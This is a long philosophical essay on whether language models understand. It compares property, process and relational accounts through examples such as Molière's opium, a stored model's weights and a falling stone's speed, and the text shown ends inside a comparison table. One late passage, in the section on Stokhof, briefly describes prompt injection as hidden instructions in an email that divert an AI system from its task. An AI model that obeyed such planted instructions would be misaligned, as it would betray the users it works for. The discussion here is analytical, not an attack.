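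Dropping such words altogether would be a loss, however. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) imagines a doctor who consults an AI model about a perplexing case. She needs to know whether the model has grasped how the disease's causes, symptoms and treatments are related, or is merely parroting medical language. The paper argues that a vocabulary without cognitive terms is too limited to draw this kind of distinction, and that people who tried to manage with one would end up reintroducing understanding "in all but name". This is a good argument for keeping the word, but it leaves open whether the word refers to a property or a process, since the doctor would need it in either case.

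### Opium and its dormitive virtue

In Molière's comedy *The Imaginary Invalid*, examiners ask a would-be doctor why opium puts people to sleep. He replies that it has a dormitive virtue, meaning a power to put people to sleep, and they congratulate him. Explaining a model's correct answers by its understanding can seem just as circular, as if it only restated that the model can answer correctly.

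The candidate's answer, that opium has a power to cause sleep, is a poor one, but if it is true, the opium made the patient sleep, rather than the warm room or a long day. A German pharmacist later isolated morphine from opium, and researchers eventually found the brain receptors it binds to. Opium had this power before anyone could explain how it worked.

"The sugar dissolved because it is soluble" is about as uninformative as the candidate's answer, and chemists have improved it in the same way. Sugar molecules have groups of atoms that attract water molecules, and a chemist can establish this for a sample that nobody has put in water.

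Whether mentioning a whirlpool explains anything depends on what one wants to explain. "The water is going round because there is a whirlpool" explains nothing, since the whirlpool *is* the water going round, but "The boat sank because it sailed into a whirlpool" is a good explanation of why the boat sank.

Suppose a woman orders dinner in French, and her friend explains that she can do this because she is fluent. The friend has ruled out that she learned only one sentence from a guidebook, and has implied that she could also dispute the bill. There may be independent evidence of her fluency, such as the ten years she spent in Lyon.

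"The model answered correctly because it understands free fall" is most like this last case. As a comment on a single answer it is not very informative, but it excludes some rival explanations, such as that the model had memorised the answer. Freeborn's definition of understanding requires a system's internal model to track a property of the target "without memorizing it". He also discusses shortcut learning, in which a system relies on a superficial feature that happened to accompany the right answer in training, such as the background of an image. A program might label every training photograph of a cow correctly by responding to the grass. It would do as well on those photographs as a program that responded to cows, but it would fail on a photograph of a cow on a beach. So an attribution of understanding can cover more than the observed episodes, and can turn out to be false.

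### If only processes are basic

The most ambitious complaint is that understanding does not exist as a lasting thing, because at bottom there are only processes. A whirlpool fits this claim well, since it keeps roughly the same shape and place while its water changes from second to second, and it disappears when the water stops. Solubility fits much less well, because a sugar cube in a closed cupboard is soluble even though it isn't dissolving. Its molecules are vibrating, but so are those of sand, which isn't soluble. Fluency is like solubility in this respect, since a French speaker can keep quiet all day without becoming less fluent. She does still depend on processes, because her brain would not survive long without blood.

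A language model depends on them even less. An engineer can copy its weights to a disk, switch everything off and leave the disk in a drawer for a year, during which no computation takes place. When someone loads the weights again, the model explains free fall as well as it did before.

Anyone who thinks understanding is like a whirlpool must say that the model's understanding stopped for a year and then started again. That isn't absurd. In the Gulf of Corryvreckan, off the west coast of Scotland, a whirlpool forms when the tide runs strongly past a pinnacle of rock on the seabed, and it dies away at slack water. Nobody thinks the rock stores the whirlpool. Yet even at slack water, a sailor who reads about the strait learns a lasting truth about what the water does there when the tide runs.

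A process metaphysics has to leave room for facts like that, whatever it takes to be basic, and Whitehead seems to do so. He says that when we examine our simplified ideas, we find highly abstract entities that correspond to the things we talk about. A property theorist can reply that by the model's understanding she just means a lasting fact about what it does when someone runs it. The metaphysical complaint shows that she is wrong only if the process theorist can also show that "understanding" refers to the whirlpool and not to the fact about the strait.

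### Which premises the property theorist denies

Property theorists have two replies to the numbered argument. One is that a property is not an ingredient. This reply disputes premise 3, the claim that people treat understanding as an item the model holds. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of a bank balance in *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind* illustrates the point. When a customer has £200 in her account, the bank is disposed to pay out that much and, unless she has an overdraft, no more. It does not keep her £200 in a labelled drawer. Dennett observes that someone can be a financial genius and know nothing about how banks maintain these dispositions. If the customer says that a payment failed because her balance was too low, nobody accuses her of reification.

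Ryle's view shows the risk in this reply. According to EBSCO's *The Concept of Mind by Gilbert Ryle*, he held that saying a sleeping man knows French does not state an additional fact about him comparable to his having grey eyes or wearing a blue suit. This avoids turning his French into a thing, but, like Ryle's "if" statements about the sleeping mathematician, it doesn't explain what he does when he wakes up. Someone who relies only on this reply may therefore avoid the charge of reification but still be open to Molière's joke.

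The other reply is that a disposition can explain the episodes once people can find its basis independently of them. This reply disputes premise 5, that the episodes are the only evidence for the understanding. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) shows what such a basis might be like. She argues that language models can have tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it in 1990, although Davies denied that neural networks could. One of his conditions is causal systematicity, which roughly means that related pieces of behaviour have a common cause inside the system.

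A model would fail the condition if its answers about a stone falling for two seconds, for three seconds and on the Moon came from three unrelated memorised passages. If one internal structure contributed to all three answers, researchers might find it, alter it and see all three go wrong together, which would give them a kind of evidence that Molière's candidate never had. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether premise 5 is true, and the answer may differ between models and even between topics.

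Premise 1, that we observe only episodes, is also doubtful for language models. Engineers with access to a model can read all of its weights, although the weights aren't labeled by function.

The two replies are in slight tension, because a customer can ignore the bank's machinery, but under the second reply, researchers should examine the model's. Dennett himself wishes the case of the mind were as straightforward as the bank's. A property theorist who uses both replies can call the structure she finds the vehicle of an ability, in Kenny's terms, but she should not call it the understanding itself, because that would bring back the ingredient she had just denied.

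### Can "the process" become a thing too?

The numbered argument also applies to careless talk of processes. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) treats meaning as "a highly contextual process" and denies that it is an object or a state, and one might say the same about understanding. Suppose someone then says that a student finally caught on because a process of understanding unfolded between her and the model. This person has observed some conversations, named what the successful ones share, and explained their success by whatever the name stands for. Molière's candidate would have given no better an explanation by citing a dormitive process.

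A process theorist can avoid this problem by describing the process as well as its result. A process has stages, so the theorist should be able to say what happens early on, what would be left unfinished if the process were interrupted, and how an observer could tell it was under way before the student gave a right answer.

*Machines of Meaning* holds that interactions between people help to make their individual "linguistic world models" converge, and it suggests studying this as a coordination problem using game theory. Researchers could test for convergence by, for instance, comparing how two people use a word before and after a month of working together. But the two people would have to retain the results of each conversation until the next, and those retained results would be standing states.

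## How do process accounts explain understanding?

Process philosophers don't deny that two people whose use of a word converges must each carry something over from one conversation to the next. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Process Philosophy* explains, they accept that some aspects of reality are stable or reliably recur, but take this stability to be the regular behaviour of organised processes. The Greek philosopher Heraclitus, for example, thought that a river stays the same river because different water keeps flowing in the same pattern. The rival tradition, substance metaphysics, takes the basic units of the world to be things that are fully what they are at any instant, so it has to explain how the river changes, while process philosophers have to explain how it stays the same.

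This doctrine doesn't settle what a process is, and process philosophers disagree about it. Many of them use the word more broadly than other people do. They count not only the baking of a loaf, which has stages, but also snowing, which doesn't develop towards anything. They also point out that some processes have no owner. A tornado, unlike a murder, isn't something that someone or something else does. So a process philosopher doesn't have to assume that understanding always belongs to a person or a machine, as the form "S understands T" suggests.

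One argument for process accounts comes from the history of science. A *Book Review* of cognitive scientist Mark Bickhard's *The Whole Person* (2025) presents his claim that science has repeatedly replaced substances with processes. Chemists once explained fire by the release of a substance called phlogiston, and now explain it as combustion. Physicists replaced caloric, the supposed fluid of heat, with the random motion of particles, and biologists replaced vital fluid with a self-reproducing process. Understanding may likewise turn out to be a process.

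These cases count against the view that understanding is a kind of stuff. They count much less against the view that it is a property, because properties survived all three changes. Dry wood is still flammable, and it still takes more heat to warm a kilogram of water by one degree than a kilogram of iron. The history also doesn't identify which process understanding would be. For that we need particular accounts, which differ greatly from each other.

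### Whitehead's occasions

Whitehead built his process metaphysics from very brief events called actual occasions. An occasion begins by taking up what has already happened, which Whitehead called "prehension" and which need not be conscious. The occasion excludes some of this past, and the rest grows together into a unity. Once the unity has formed, the occasion ends, and later occasions can take it up in turn.

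On a process account, understanding is something that happens. Suppose a student has just heard that a falling stone keeps gaining speed. She combines this with an earlier remark about average speeds and her memory of dropping pebbles from a bridge, while the traffic outside plays no part. Suddenly she sees why doubling the time quadruples the distance. That event is soon past, and her next thought builds on it. The account also explains why the same words can baffle another student, who brings a different past to them.

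The example is too large, because a single thought would involve a great many occasions. In Whitehead's system, anything that lasts, including the student, is a pattern that one occasion after another repeats.

Whitehead thought that everything consists of occasions, even a stone, so finding them in a computer would not show whether it understands. Each forward pass of a language model may look like an occasion, since it draws on earlier text and ends in a single result. But one would also have to show that these occasions combine into some larger unity, as those in a student's brain presumably do when she comes to understand something.

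Another difficulty is that Whitehead's idea of an occasion doesn't by itself distinguish understanding from misunderstanding, in people or machines, though he had more to say about the higher forms of mental activity. If the student comes away convinced that heavy stones fall faster because they are heavy, her past has still grown together into a new unity.

### Bickhard on being wrong

Error is central to Bickhard's theory, interactivism. *The interactivist model* (Bickhard, 2009) argues that substance metaphysics makes it impossible to explain how norms could arise in a physical world, and that process metaphysics makes it possible. A norm here is any standard by which something can succeed or fail.

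Bickhard's explanation starts with systems that physicists describe as far from equilibrium, such as a candle flame. Unlike a pebble, which lasts if left alone, a flame lasts only while wax vapour and oxygen keep flowing in. It helps to maintain itself, because its heat melts more wax and draws in fresh air. Bickhard says that whatever helps to maintain such a system has a function *for that system*. This is already a modest kind of norm, since the heat can serve this function well or badly.

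Unlike a flame, which can't do anything different when its wax runs low, some bacteria can switch between ways of maintaining themselves. Such a bacterium keeps swimming while it is heading towards more sugar, but tumbles and sets off in a new direction when the sugar thins out. By continuing to swim, it in effect anticipates that swimming will help to maintain it. This anticipation can be false, as when the bacterium swims towards a sweetener that attracts it but doesn't feed it. Bickhard, in *Function, Anticipation, Representation*, holds that representation first emerges in the anticipation involved in selecting an action.

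The bacterium doesn't need a picture of sugar for this. Whether its anticipation is true depends on countless conditions, such as the absence of poison, but the bacterium doesn't have to represent any of them explicitly. Bickhard thinks this is why attempts to spell out everything an intelligent system takes for granted never end.

The theory also explains how a system can find out that it is wrong. A creature anticipates the result of an action and then acts. If it ends up in a condition it didn't anticipate, its anticipation was wrong, and a more complex animal can learn from the error. Suppose understanding instead consisted of having inner marks that correspond to things outside. To check its mark for sugar, a creature would have to compare the mark with the sugar, which it could reach only through further marks. A representationalist may answer that noticing an unexpected condition also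 requires an inner mark. That may be so, but this mark only has to register that an anticipation failed, which is easier than checking whether a mark matches something outside.

On this account, a student who understands free fall would know what to expect if she dropped a stone from higher up, timed the fall again or imagined dropping it on the Moon. If she expects the stone to fall twice as far in twice the time, she can discover her mistake by timing drops from a tall building with a stopwatch.

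Language models don't fit this theory well. A procedure outside the model corrects its predictions during training, and once the model is in use, it usually has no actual next token to compare them with. An AI agent that writes a program, runs it and reads the error message is closer to the student with the stopwatch. It still isn't much like the bacterium, because a failed program doesn't threaten the agent's existence.

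### Words as constraints

Gregoromichelaki and Mills (2025), in *Process and Dynamics in AI and Language Use*, apply Bickhard's idea of anticipation to language and reach a more generous conclusion about AI. They are responding to the symbol grounding problem, the question of how the symbols a computer manipulates could be connected to anything in the world. Many critics of language models think the models have learned the forms of words without this connection.

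Gregoromichelaki and Mills think the problem rests on a mistaken idea of what words are. Following the cognitive scientist Joanna Rączaszek-Leonardi, they treat a word as a constraint on interaction, which makes some next moves easier and others harder. When a climber shouts "Rock!", the people below press themselves against the cliff without first matching the word to an object and working out what to do.

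Conversation moves quickly, while words and the habits that go with them change slowly. These words and habits guide conversation, but speakers also adjust their words, sometimes within a single conversation. Gregoromichelaki and Mills therefore describe a grammar as a set of skills for finding one's way through interactions, not as a code that links forms to meanings.

Gregoromichelaki and Mills use this account to explain why language models work so well. Written words last longer than spoken ones, so they can organise larger patterns, such as plots, genres and styles. A model trained on enormous amounts of text picks up what each passage makes it possible to write next. Since Gregoromichelaki and Mills don't separate the form of a word from its function, they don't think a model first learns empty forms that something else must then fill. They find it implausible that models only simulate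 a grasp of symbols, and they credit models with conceptual abilities, "however defective". They also want to abandon human exceptionalism, the view that human minds are different in kind from everything else. They think agency comes in degrees, and that how much an AI system has depends partly on what people use it for, how far they intervene and what the other participants can do.

They do see a large difference between models and people. People learn as they act, so nobody can neatly separate the two. A trained model doesn't learn in this way, because processing its context never changes its weights.

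This view shares its main weakness with Whitehead's. Gregoromichelaki and Mills find the basis of agency in the most elementary material processes, but many things constrain what happens next, including a closed level crossing, which doesn't understand anything. If understanding comes in degrees, Gregoromichelaki and Mills should still explain what a system with more of it can do that a level crossing can't. Bickhard's error detection would be one answer, and researchers could test it.

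### Making sense of things

Enactive theorists are more demanding. De Jaegher and Di Paolo (2007), in *Participatory Sense-Making*, begin their account of sense-making with what keeps an organism in existence. In a cell, chemical reactions build a membrane that keeps the chemicals close enough to react. Each process in such a network depends on at least one of the others. The network is also precarious, meaning its processes would tend to run down if it stopped holding together.

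Because a cell can fall apart, things in its surroundings can be good for it, like sugar, or bad for it, like poison. An organism that adjusts its behaviour to this difference has a point of view in a minimal sense, and De Jaegher and Di Paolo call this activity sense-making. Every encounter between an organism and its surroundings is physical, but to be cognitive as well, it must have significance for the organism itself.

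They use the example of a sponge. A person finds out that a sponge is soft by squeezing it, and an ant walks across the same sponge as though it were solid ground. Softness, they say, isn't found in the sponge but in how it responds to a particular kind of body. (A property theorist will reply that softness is a disposition, and that the sponge has it before anyone squeezes. Both descriptions seem fair, as long as the disposition is relative to the size and strength of whoever does the squeezing.)

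An interaction between two organisms can begin to sustain itself. For example, two people meet in a narrow corridor and both step to the same side, then both step back and are face to face again. Neither wants the encounter to continue, but each attempt to end it prolongs it. De Jaegher and Di Paolo conclude that listing what each participant intends cannot fully explain an interaction.

Interaction can also shape meanings. In a recorded video call with a slight delay, one speaker calls a presentation "pretty good". After a pause, she adds, "If you're into that kind of work." The other speaker then agrees, without enthusiasm, that someone has to do it. He may have liked the presentation as much as she did, but the delay sounded like disagreement, so she toned down her praise and he adjusted to the new tone. Together they arrived at a lukewarm judgement that perhaps neither held before. De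 Jaegher and Di Paolo call this participatory sense-making. *Enactive Intersubjectivity* makes the more general claim that social understanding arises from moment to moment between people, not from one person's private theorising about another.

An experiment with babies suggests how early this begins. A baby and his mother interacted through television screens. When the researchers replaced his mother's live picture with a recording from earlier in the same session, the baby became upset. Her face was as expressive as before, but it no longer responded to him.

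A chatbot would pass this test, at least in text, because its replies depend on what the student has just written. But De Jaegher and Di Paolo also require both participants in a social interaction to be autonomous and to remain so, and by their definition a chatbot is not autonomous. If one dancer goes completely limp, for example, the two are no longer dancing together, because the other is carrying them around the floor like a doll. By this standard, a student who discusses falling stones with a language model is making sense of them alone, using the model as an unusually responsive instrument.

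Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) take roughly this view in *Transforming Agency*, although they think that calling models mere statistical parrots underrates them. They describe a chatbot as an "interlocutor automaton" and a library that talks. People can imagine conversations with absent friends, filling in both sides. A chatbot produces real replies, but the user still imagines the partner who seems to be behind them. On this view, the conversational experience is genuine even though only the user is an agent.

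### Can a data set contain a language?

Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, extend the enactive view to language as a whole. They regard language as a way of acting, so they deny that a language is complete or that data could capture all of it. In their view, language requires a body, participation with others and precariousness, meaning that speakers have something to lose.

One of their examples is algospeak, the coded vocabulary people use online when they expect software to suppress certain words. Someone might write "unalive" instead of "kill". Once moderators learn the new word, people may need another. A data set can record the words people used last year, but the activity that produced them has since changed. A model can learn what "unalive" means and can invent other codes if asked, but it doesn't risk having its own posts removed.

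*How Do I Know What to Say Next?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the linguist Roy Harris's theory that language is inseparable from the situations in which people use it. The paper describes a body of text as the residue of past linguistic acts, and argues that the gap between statistical competence and taking part in a situation is not merely a matter of scale or data. Footprints on a beach are also a residue, and adding more of them will never produce a walk. But a good tracker can learn a lot about walking from footprints, including who was limping, so it doesn't follow that a system trained on text learns nothing about the linguistic acts that produced it.

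The blogger Stephen Downes thinks Birhane and McGann are attacking a position nobody holds, since he knows of no one who says language models are complete in either respect. Birhane and McGann could answer that people often rely on an assumption without stating it, as when they infer from a high score on a language test that a model has mastered language.

Even so, incompleteness seems to be the weaker part of their argument. No English speaker knows all of English, and a six-year-old who has never heard of algospeak understands much of what people say to her. If understanding required the whole of a language, nobody would understand anything. The child differs from a language model because she takes part in language with a body and something at stake. Birhane and McGann's conclusion therefore depends on whether understanding requires this kind of participation, which a larger data set wouldn't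 settle.

### Fluent language without a living body

Enactive theorists long held that only a living being that makes sense of its world could use language competently. Language models now use it very competently. *Sense-Making Reconsidered* points out that enactive theorists must therefore either accept that language models make sense of things without living bodies or give up the claim that competent language requires sense-making.

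*Sense-Making Reconsidered* argues for accepting models as sense-makers. It disputes the claim, made in a book by Frank, Thompson and Gleiser (2024), that no AI system comes close to grasping what is relevant in a situation. That claim was persuasive largely because older systems kept failing at common sense, a problem that language models have effectively overcome in practice. Separating competence from sense-making would also create a problem for enactive theorists, who hold that human thought is bound up with lived experience. Their view is harder to believe if something can do so much of the same work without any such experience.

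But accepting models as sense-makers also raises a problem, because it is unclear what remains of the enactive definition if a model has no existence of its own to protect. *Sense-Making Reconsidered* argues that technology gives models a distinctive embodiment, and invites enactive theorists to work out which features of sense-making are universal and which are specific to organic life. Until someone does this, saying that models make sense of things adds little to saying that they use language well.

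Another possibility is that competent language requires sense-making somewhere in its history, but not in the system that produces the words. In *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, Durt distinguishes the situation in which people use language from "co-text", the text surrounding a word. Durt thinks that models compute only with co-text and don't understand meaning. On this view, models still write fluently because the patterns in their training text come from millions of writers who were making sense of real situations.

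This explanation fits the enactive definition better, since it doesn't require anything to matter to the model. It works best for questions similar to ones people have already written about. When a student asks how a stone would fall on a planet she has just made up, no writer has made sense of that planet, so the model has to use what it learned in a new way. Durt can reply that the patterns are general enough to cover the new case. But a general pattern that a system applies correctly to new cases is close to what many property theorists mean by understanding.

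### What lasts between uses

One obvious objection to all these accounts is that understanding lasts while no relevant process is going on. Examples are a mathematician who understands calculus while asleep and a language model stored on a disk.

A process philosopher can point out that processes, like the whirlpool at Corryvreckan, may stop and resume. P. F. Strawson argued that people could not keep track of anything in a shared world unless material bodies were basic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that people also keep track of processes, and can say of a trickle that it "was gone for a minute, but then it came again". Similarly, one could say that the mathematician's understanding stopped at midnight and returned at seven.

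So an interrupted process can count as the same process when it resumes, but the objection was about why it resumes. The trickle returned because the gutter still leaked in the same place. If a similar lasting condition explains why the mathematician can differentiate x² in the morning, the property theorist will say that condition is what she meant by understanding.

A better reply is that the gutter is also a process, only a slower one. This is quite plausible for the mathematician. Her brain cells continually break down and replace the proteins in the connections between them, so the connections last through a night's sleep even though their material changes. On this view, the apparent standing state is the regular behaviour of an organised process, as the doctrine requires.

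The reply works much less well for a disk in a drawer. The disk doesn't rebuild its contents, which, like the pebble, stay as they are because nothing disturbs them. A process philosopher can say that the disk's atoms are processes, and physics may support this, but the same is true of a disk full of holiday photographs. The two disks differ in how their material is arranged, and an arrangement is a property.

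Some process philosophers would accept this. The *Process Philosophy* entry describes accounts of the self that include capacities, tendencies and dispositions along with actions. Such a theorist can agree that the mathematician has a lasting disposition and still insist that processes built and maintain it. This position seems defensible, but holding it means giving up the claim that understanding exists only while it is being exercised.

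It also suggests a real difference between the mathematician and the model. She maintains her own ability, and using it changes her, whereas using the model leaves its weights as they were. Barandiaran and Almendros compare a trained model to Leonard, the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and leaves himself notes. The comparison is apt, but Leonard keeps the understanding he already had. He still understands English and can still drive a car.

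### Which processes count?

The other objection is that language models run processes too, so a critic who wants to exclude them needs a further condition. Barandiaran and Almendros propose three, though for autonomous agency and not specifically for understanding. The system must produce or at least sustain itself, its norms must arise from its own existence, and it must be the source of its actions. They conclude that models don't meet the first two and only partly meet the third, because a model waits for a prompt but can steer itself to some extent by adding to its own text.

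It is hard to dispute that models don't sustain themselves, since engineers keep the machines running and the hardware doesn't depend on what it computes. A patient on a ventilator also needs outside support and can still understand calculus, but De Jaegher and Di Paolo can account for her because they allow an autonomous system to depend on outside conditions as well as on itself. Her cells are still rebuilding one another. But a flame helps to sustain itself and understands nothing, so self-maintenance is at most part of what understanding requires. Barandiaran and Almendros think that a network of habits can sustain itself without metabolism, so a machine might one day meet the condition without being alive in the usual sense.

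Perhaps self-maintenance matters because it gives a system something to lose. Developers choose the goal that a model's training serves, and the model doesn't suffer if it fails to meet that goal. A student's goals also often come from others, such as teachers and examiners, but she can make them her own, and failing may hurt. It is less clear what having something to lose has to do with understanding why stones fall. A bacterium can die but has no idea of free fall, while a physicist who has stopped caring about anything, including her own survival, may still understand it perfectly. Having something to lose could explain why organisms first came to understand things without being part of what understanding is.

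Detecting one's own errors is more closely connected with understanding. We would hesitate to say that a student understood free fall if she could never tell when an answer was wrong. But machines are better at detecting their errors than at staying alive. Barandiaran and Almendros wrote that a model never detects its mistakes unless someone prompts it to look. That is no longer true of models that reason at length before answering, since they often reject a step partway through and try another. Agents that run their own programs can also discover that a prediction was false.

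Bickhard could reply that when an AI agent's program crashes, the failure matters to the person who wanted the program. It is a failure *for the agent* only if the agent has norms of its own, which on his theory begin with self-maintenance. This reply makes his account consistent, but it again raises the question of why an error about falling stones has to endanger whoever makes it. Some AI systems at least partly meet the condition most clearly connected with understanding free fall, while the conditions that models clearly fail to meet have a doubtful connection with it.

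A property theorist could also require that a system be precarious or able to notice its own mistakes, since an organism has both properties even while it sleeps. Either requirement would exclude the same machines as it does in a process theory.

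## How do relational accounts explain understanding?

A process theorist who locates understanding between a student and a language model is already describing a relation, but not all relations are processes. "Relational" can mean at least four things in this debate. Someone's understanding of free fall may depend on her connection to falling objects. It may depend on her past, including how she learned words like "speed", and on the surroundings in which she uses them. It may depend on the person she is talking to. Or it may depend on a community that has standards for understanding and counts her as meeting them. An argument for one of these relations doesn't automatically support the others, since a person can have some without having all of them. A physicist stranded alone on an island, for example, has dropped plenty of stones and has years of training, but she has no one to talk to.

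Suppose a stone has fallen 4.9t² metres after t seconds, and someone asks how fast it is moving after 3 seconds. Differentiating gives a speed of 9.8t metres per second, which is 29.4 metres per second when t is 3. A pupil, a civil engineer and a language model all write this answer with the same two lines of working. Relational theorists disagree about what else must be true before any of them counts as understanding calculus.

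### Things, and a past among them

Many critics of language models focus on a system's connection to things. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that meaning links words to what speakers intend by them. They concluded that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning, because these intentions concern something outside language. Freeborn, who treats understanding as a property, also requires a system's internal model to connect with what it models, so this requirement doesn't separate relational theorists from their opponents.

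Durt thinks theories of meaning based on reference are too simple, because words do more than stand for things (saying "sorry" makes an apology) and the things people talk about already have a place in their lives. He therefore gives more weight to context than to reference alone. For him, context includes the speaker's purpose and the habits people share, as well as the surrounding words (the co-text).

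The computer scientist Christopher Manning, one of Durt's opponents, uses the example of the shehnai, an Indian wind instrument. Someone who has never seen or heard one still learns something about the word when a friend tells her that a shehnai is like an oboe. Manning concludes that understanding meaning consists in understanding networks of connections between linguistic forms, and that language models therefore learn meanings. Durt replies that the friend's explanation helps only someone who already knows what some of its words mean. A child can often learn the word "cat" from a single example because the animal is already part of her world.

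Durt argues that adding a camera wouldn't help, because the model would only receive more data to relate to other data. But this argument seems to rule out understanding in children too, since a child's eyes also send her brain nothing but signals, which it relates to other signals. Durt can answer that things matter to the child before she has any words, but then the important difference is the one enactive theorists emphasise, not the difference between context and co-text.

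Durt focuses instead on how far co-text can make up for missing context, and he thinks it does so remarkably well. In *Against AI Understanding and Sentience*, Durt, Froese and Fuchs asked GPT-3, a model from 2020, a question from a Covid pandemic survey about whether anything had seemed strange or unfamiliar. It produced a believable account of anxiety and intrusive thoughts. They attribute this to common patterns in how people write, without crediting the model with understanding or feeling. The missing past matters a great deal here, since a report of anxiety is false if nobody was anxious, but it matters less for the falling stone, because 29.4 is correct whoever works it out.

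Miroshnychenko and Beknazarov, in *Semi-Participants*, think the past has to include shared practical activity. Children, for example, acquire arithmetic by handling objects, noticing patterns, putting them into words and learning from their mistakes. A model works with the written traces of such activities. Miroshnychenko and Beknazarov call it a semi-participant because it doesn't help to create, negotiate or repair the norms of the activity as a full participant does.

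By that standard, however, the pupil may also be only a semi-participant in calculus, since mathematicians settled its rules long before she was born. Miroshnychenko and Beknazarov could reply that she can question those rules and change her own aims. That may well be true, but it concerns what she can do now, however she gained the ability.

### The other party in the conversation

Noller (2025), in *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction*, argues that language models are "a processual and relational phenomenon" rather than objects. He treats intelligence as a process that people carry out with their bodies, tools and surroundings. He therefore asks how intelligent performances arise when people and machines interact, not whether a machine possesses intelligence. He reads the Turing test the same way, because it examines whether a machine can take part in a conversation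 and ignores its inner states.

Noller builds on the philosopher Don Ihde's classification of relations between people and technology. Ihde distinguishes technologies that people perceive through, such as glasses, from those they read, such as a thermometer, those they face as though dealing with someone else, such as a robot, and those they barely notice, such as central heating. Noller adds extension relations, in which a technology becomes part of a person's thinking and acting. De Jaegher and Di Paolo's participatory sense-making requires two autonomous partners, but Noller allows a model to contribute through language alone.

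This is a sensible way to study a pupil who does her calculus homework with a model, but it doesn't replace the question of what she understands, because her teacher will want to know what she can do without the model. Noller himself discusses warnings that people can lose skills by relying on automated systems, and describing that loss requires saying what a person can do without the system.

In *ChatGPT*, Coeckelbergh and Gunkel (2023) take a more radical view. They want to drop the distinction between what the program appears to be and what it really is, which is assumed alike by people who dismiss ChatGPT, people who fear its deceptions and people who see real intelligence in it. They describe a text as the product of a performance in which the user, the developers, the company and the program all take part. The text's meaning arises in this performance, which includes the reading, rather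 than from an author's prior intention. They point out that a dictionary explains words only with other words, so they don't think a model needs anything outside its texts to produce text that makes sense, though Durt draws nearly the opposite conclusion from dictionaries.

If Coeckelbergh and Gunkel are right, it is a mistake to say that a model only seems to understand. But teachers distinguish between seeming to understand and understanding without relying on metaphysics. A pupil who copied 29.4 from her neighbour seems to understand calculus, and her teacher can discover that she doesn't by changing the 3 in the question to a 5. The two pupils' written answers mean the same thing to any reader, so we can't tell from the meaning of a text whether its writer understood it.

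### Stokhof's travelling concept

Krämer (2025) places much of the debate on a spectrum between the view that chatbots only calculate likely words and are blind to meaning, and the opposite view. Stokhof thinks that both sides start from human understanding, tacitly assume that it is an "individual property" residing in a person's brain or mental state, and then look for something similar in the machine.

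Stokhof starts instead from Wittgenstein's comparison of understanding with an ability, and adds that a community's practices determine what someone must be able to do to count as understanding. He compares "understand" with "tall". A boy can be tall for a twelve-year-old but short for a basketball player, and a pupil can understand calculus well for her age.

The pupil probably meets her teacher's standard if she can find the speed at other times too. The engineer needs more than this. She should know, for instance, that a falling tennis ball would be moving noticeably slower than 29.4 metres per second, because of air resistance. A professor should be able to explain how anything can have a speed at an instant, when it covers no distance in no time. Between 3 seconds and 3 + h seconds, the stone's average speed is

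29.4 + 4.9h

metres per second, which gets as close as we like to 29.4 as h shrinks.

Stokhof calls understanding a travelling concept, meaning that people use it in many practices and adapt it to what matters in each. None of these uses is the standard by which to judge the others. He also thinks that understanding belongs to a web of abilities. His watch, for example, reminds him to stand up every hour, even when he is ill. It responds to the time but can't tell when its usual response is inappropriate, so in that respect it doesn't understand.

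A machine might meet the professor's standard and still not count as taking part in the practice, just as a car can outrun a sprinter but can't compete in the 100 metres. Stokhof adds two conditions for participants. First, what they do must be close to people's central concerns. The chess computer Deep Blue shocked chess players when it beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but most people don't play chess, whereas nearly everyone asks questions and holds conversations. Second, participants must have some autonomy, which Stokhof explains as a kind of unpredictability that others can make sense of. A calculator lacks autonomy because it follows rules set by people, and a bingo machine lacks it because its results are random. A good conversational partner might show it by bringing up a new but related topic.

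Stokhof doubts that current AI systems are autonomous enough. As evidence he cites prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in an email or other data to divert a system from its task. He thinks people's ability to reflect on the motives of others protects them. But employees also send money to fraudsters after reading a forged email from the boss, so people and AI systems differ at most in degree here.

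He also says that understanding language requires accountability, meaning that a speaker is willing and able to justify what she says and respond to criticism. Human understanding involves the body as well. Someone who says that Amsterdam is in the Netherlands but can't find either on a map doesn't really know where Amsterdam is. Stokhof concludes that chatbots without bodies don't understand language as people do, and that calling what they do "understanding" splits the concept in two. Robots might reunite it, and if people come to accept AI systems in their practices, he writes, the concept "will travel a bit in their direction".

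His conditions for participants explain quite well when people would treat a machine as one of their own, but it is less clear that they are conditions for understanding. A mathematician can understand a problem that nobody else cares about, and a pupil whose solutions are completely predictable may understand calculus very well.

### Commitments and entitlements

The philosopher Robert Brandom's *Making It Explicit* (1994) sets out a theory of language based on accountability. Anyone who asserts something undertakes a commitment, and other people may ask what entitles the speaker to it. If the pupil says that the stone is moving at 29.4 metres per second, she is also committed to saying that it will cover more than 29 metres in the next second, since it is still speeding up. If she then says it will cover only 20, her teacher can ask her to withdraw one of the two statements. Speakers keep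 track of each other's commitments and entitlements, which Brandom calls scorekeeping. On his account, understanding an assertion means being able to keep track of what follows from it and whether the speaker is entitled to it.

Inferentialism has one part about meaning and another about the norms of using language. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism? (2024)* suggests that text-only models may fit "hyper-inferentialism", the view that inferences between sentences are enough for meaning. They don't fit Brandom's version, which also includes the steps from seeing something to reporting it and from deciding to acting. Models that process both images and text might fit it.

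Fenoglio uses the part about norms to reach a much less favourable verdict. In a conversation with a model, he argues, only the human enforces correctness, bears responsibility and decides what an answer counts for. He regards understanding as a status within a practice, one that no improvement in a model's abilities could give it. The model would need a position in which others could challenge it, sanction it and withdraw its entitlements. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could create such a position.

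Being answerable matters when a bridge collapses, but a four-year-old who understands that the stove is hot bears hardly any responsibility for what she says. Brandom's followers can reply that she enters the practice through adults who already correct her and ask her why. If that is enough, Fenoglio has to explain why correcting a model in conversation and asking it for reasons is not enough.

### The same answer, judged by each account

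The table shows how the accounts would judge the answer of 29.4.

| What understanding depends on | Pupil | Engineer | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A link to things | Has one: she has watched stones fall | Has one: she also measures how things move | Lacks one if it has only text |
| A past and surroundings (Durt; Miroshnychenko and Beknazarov) | Learned the words in lessons and in daily life | Has also used them on building sites | Has only the written traces of such activities |
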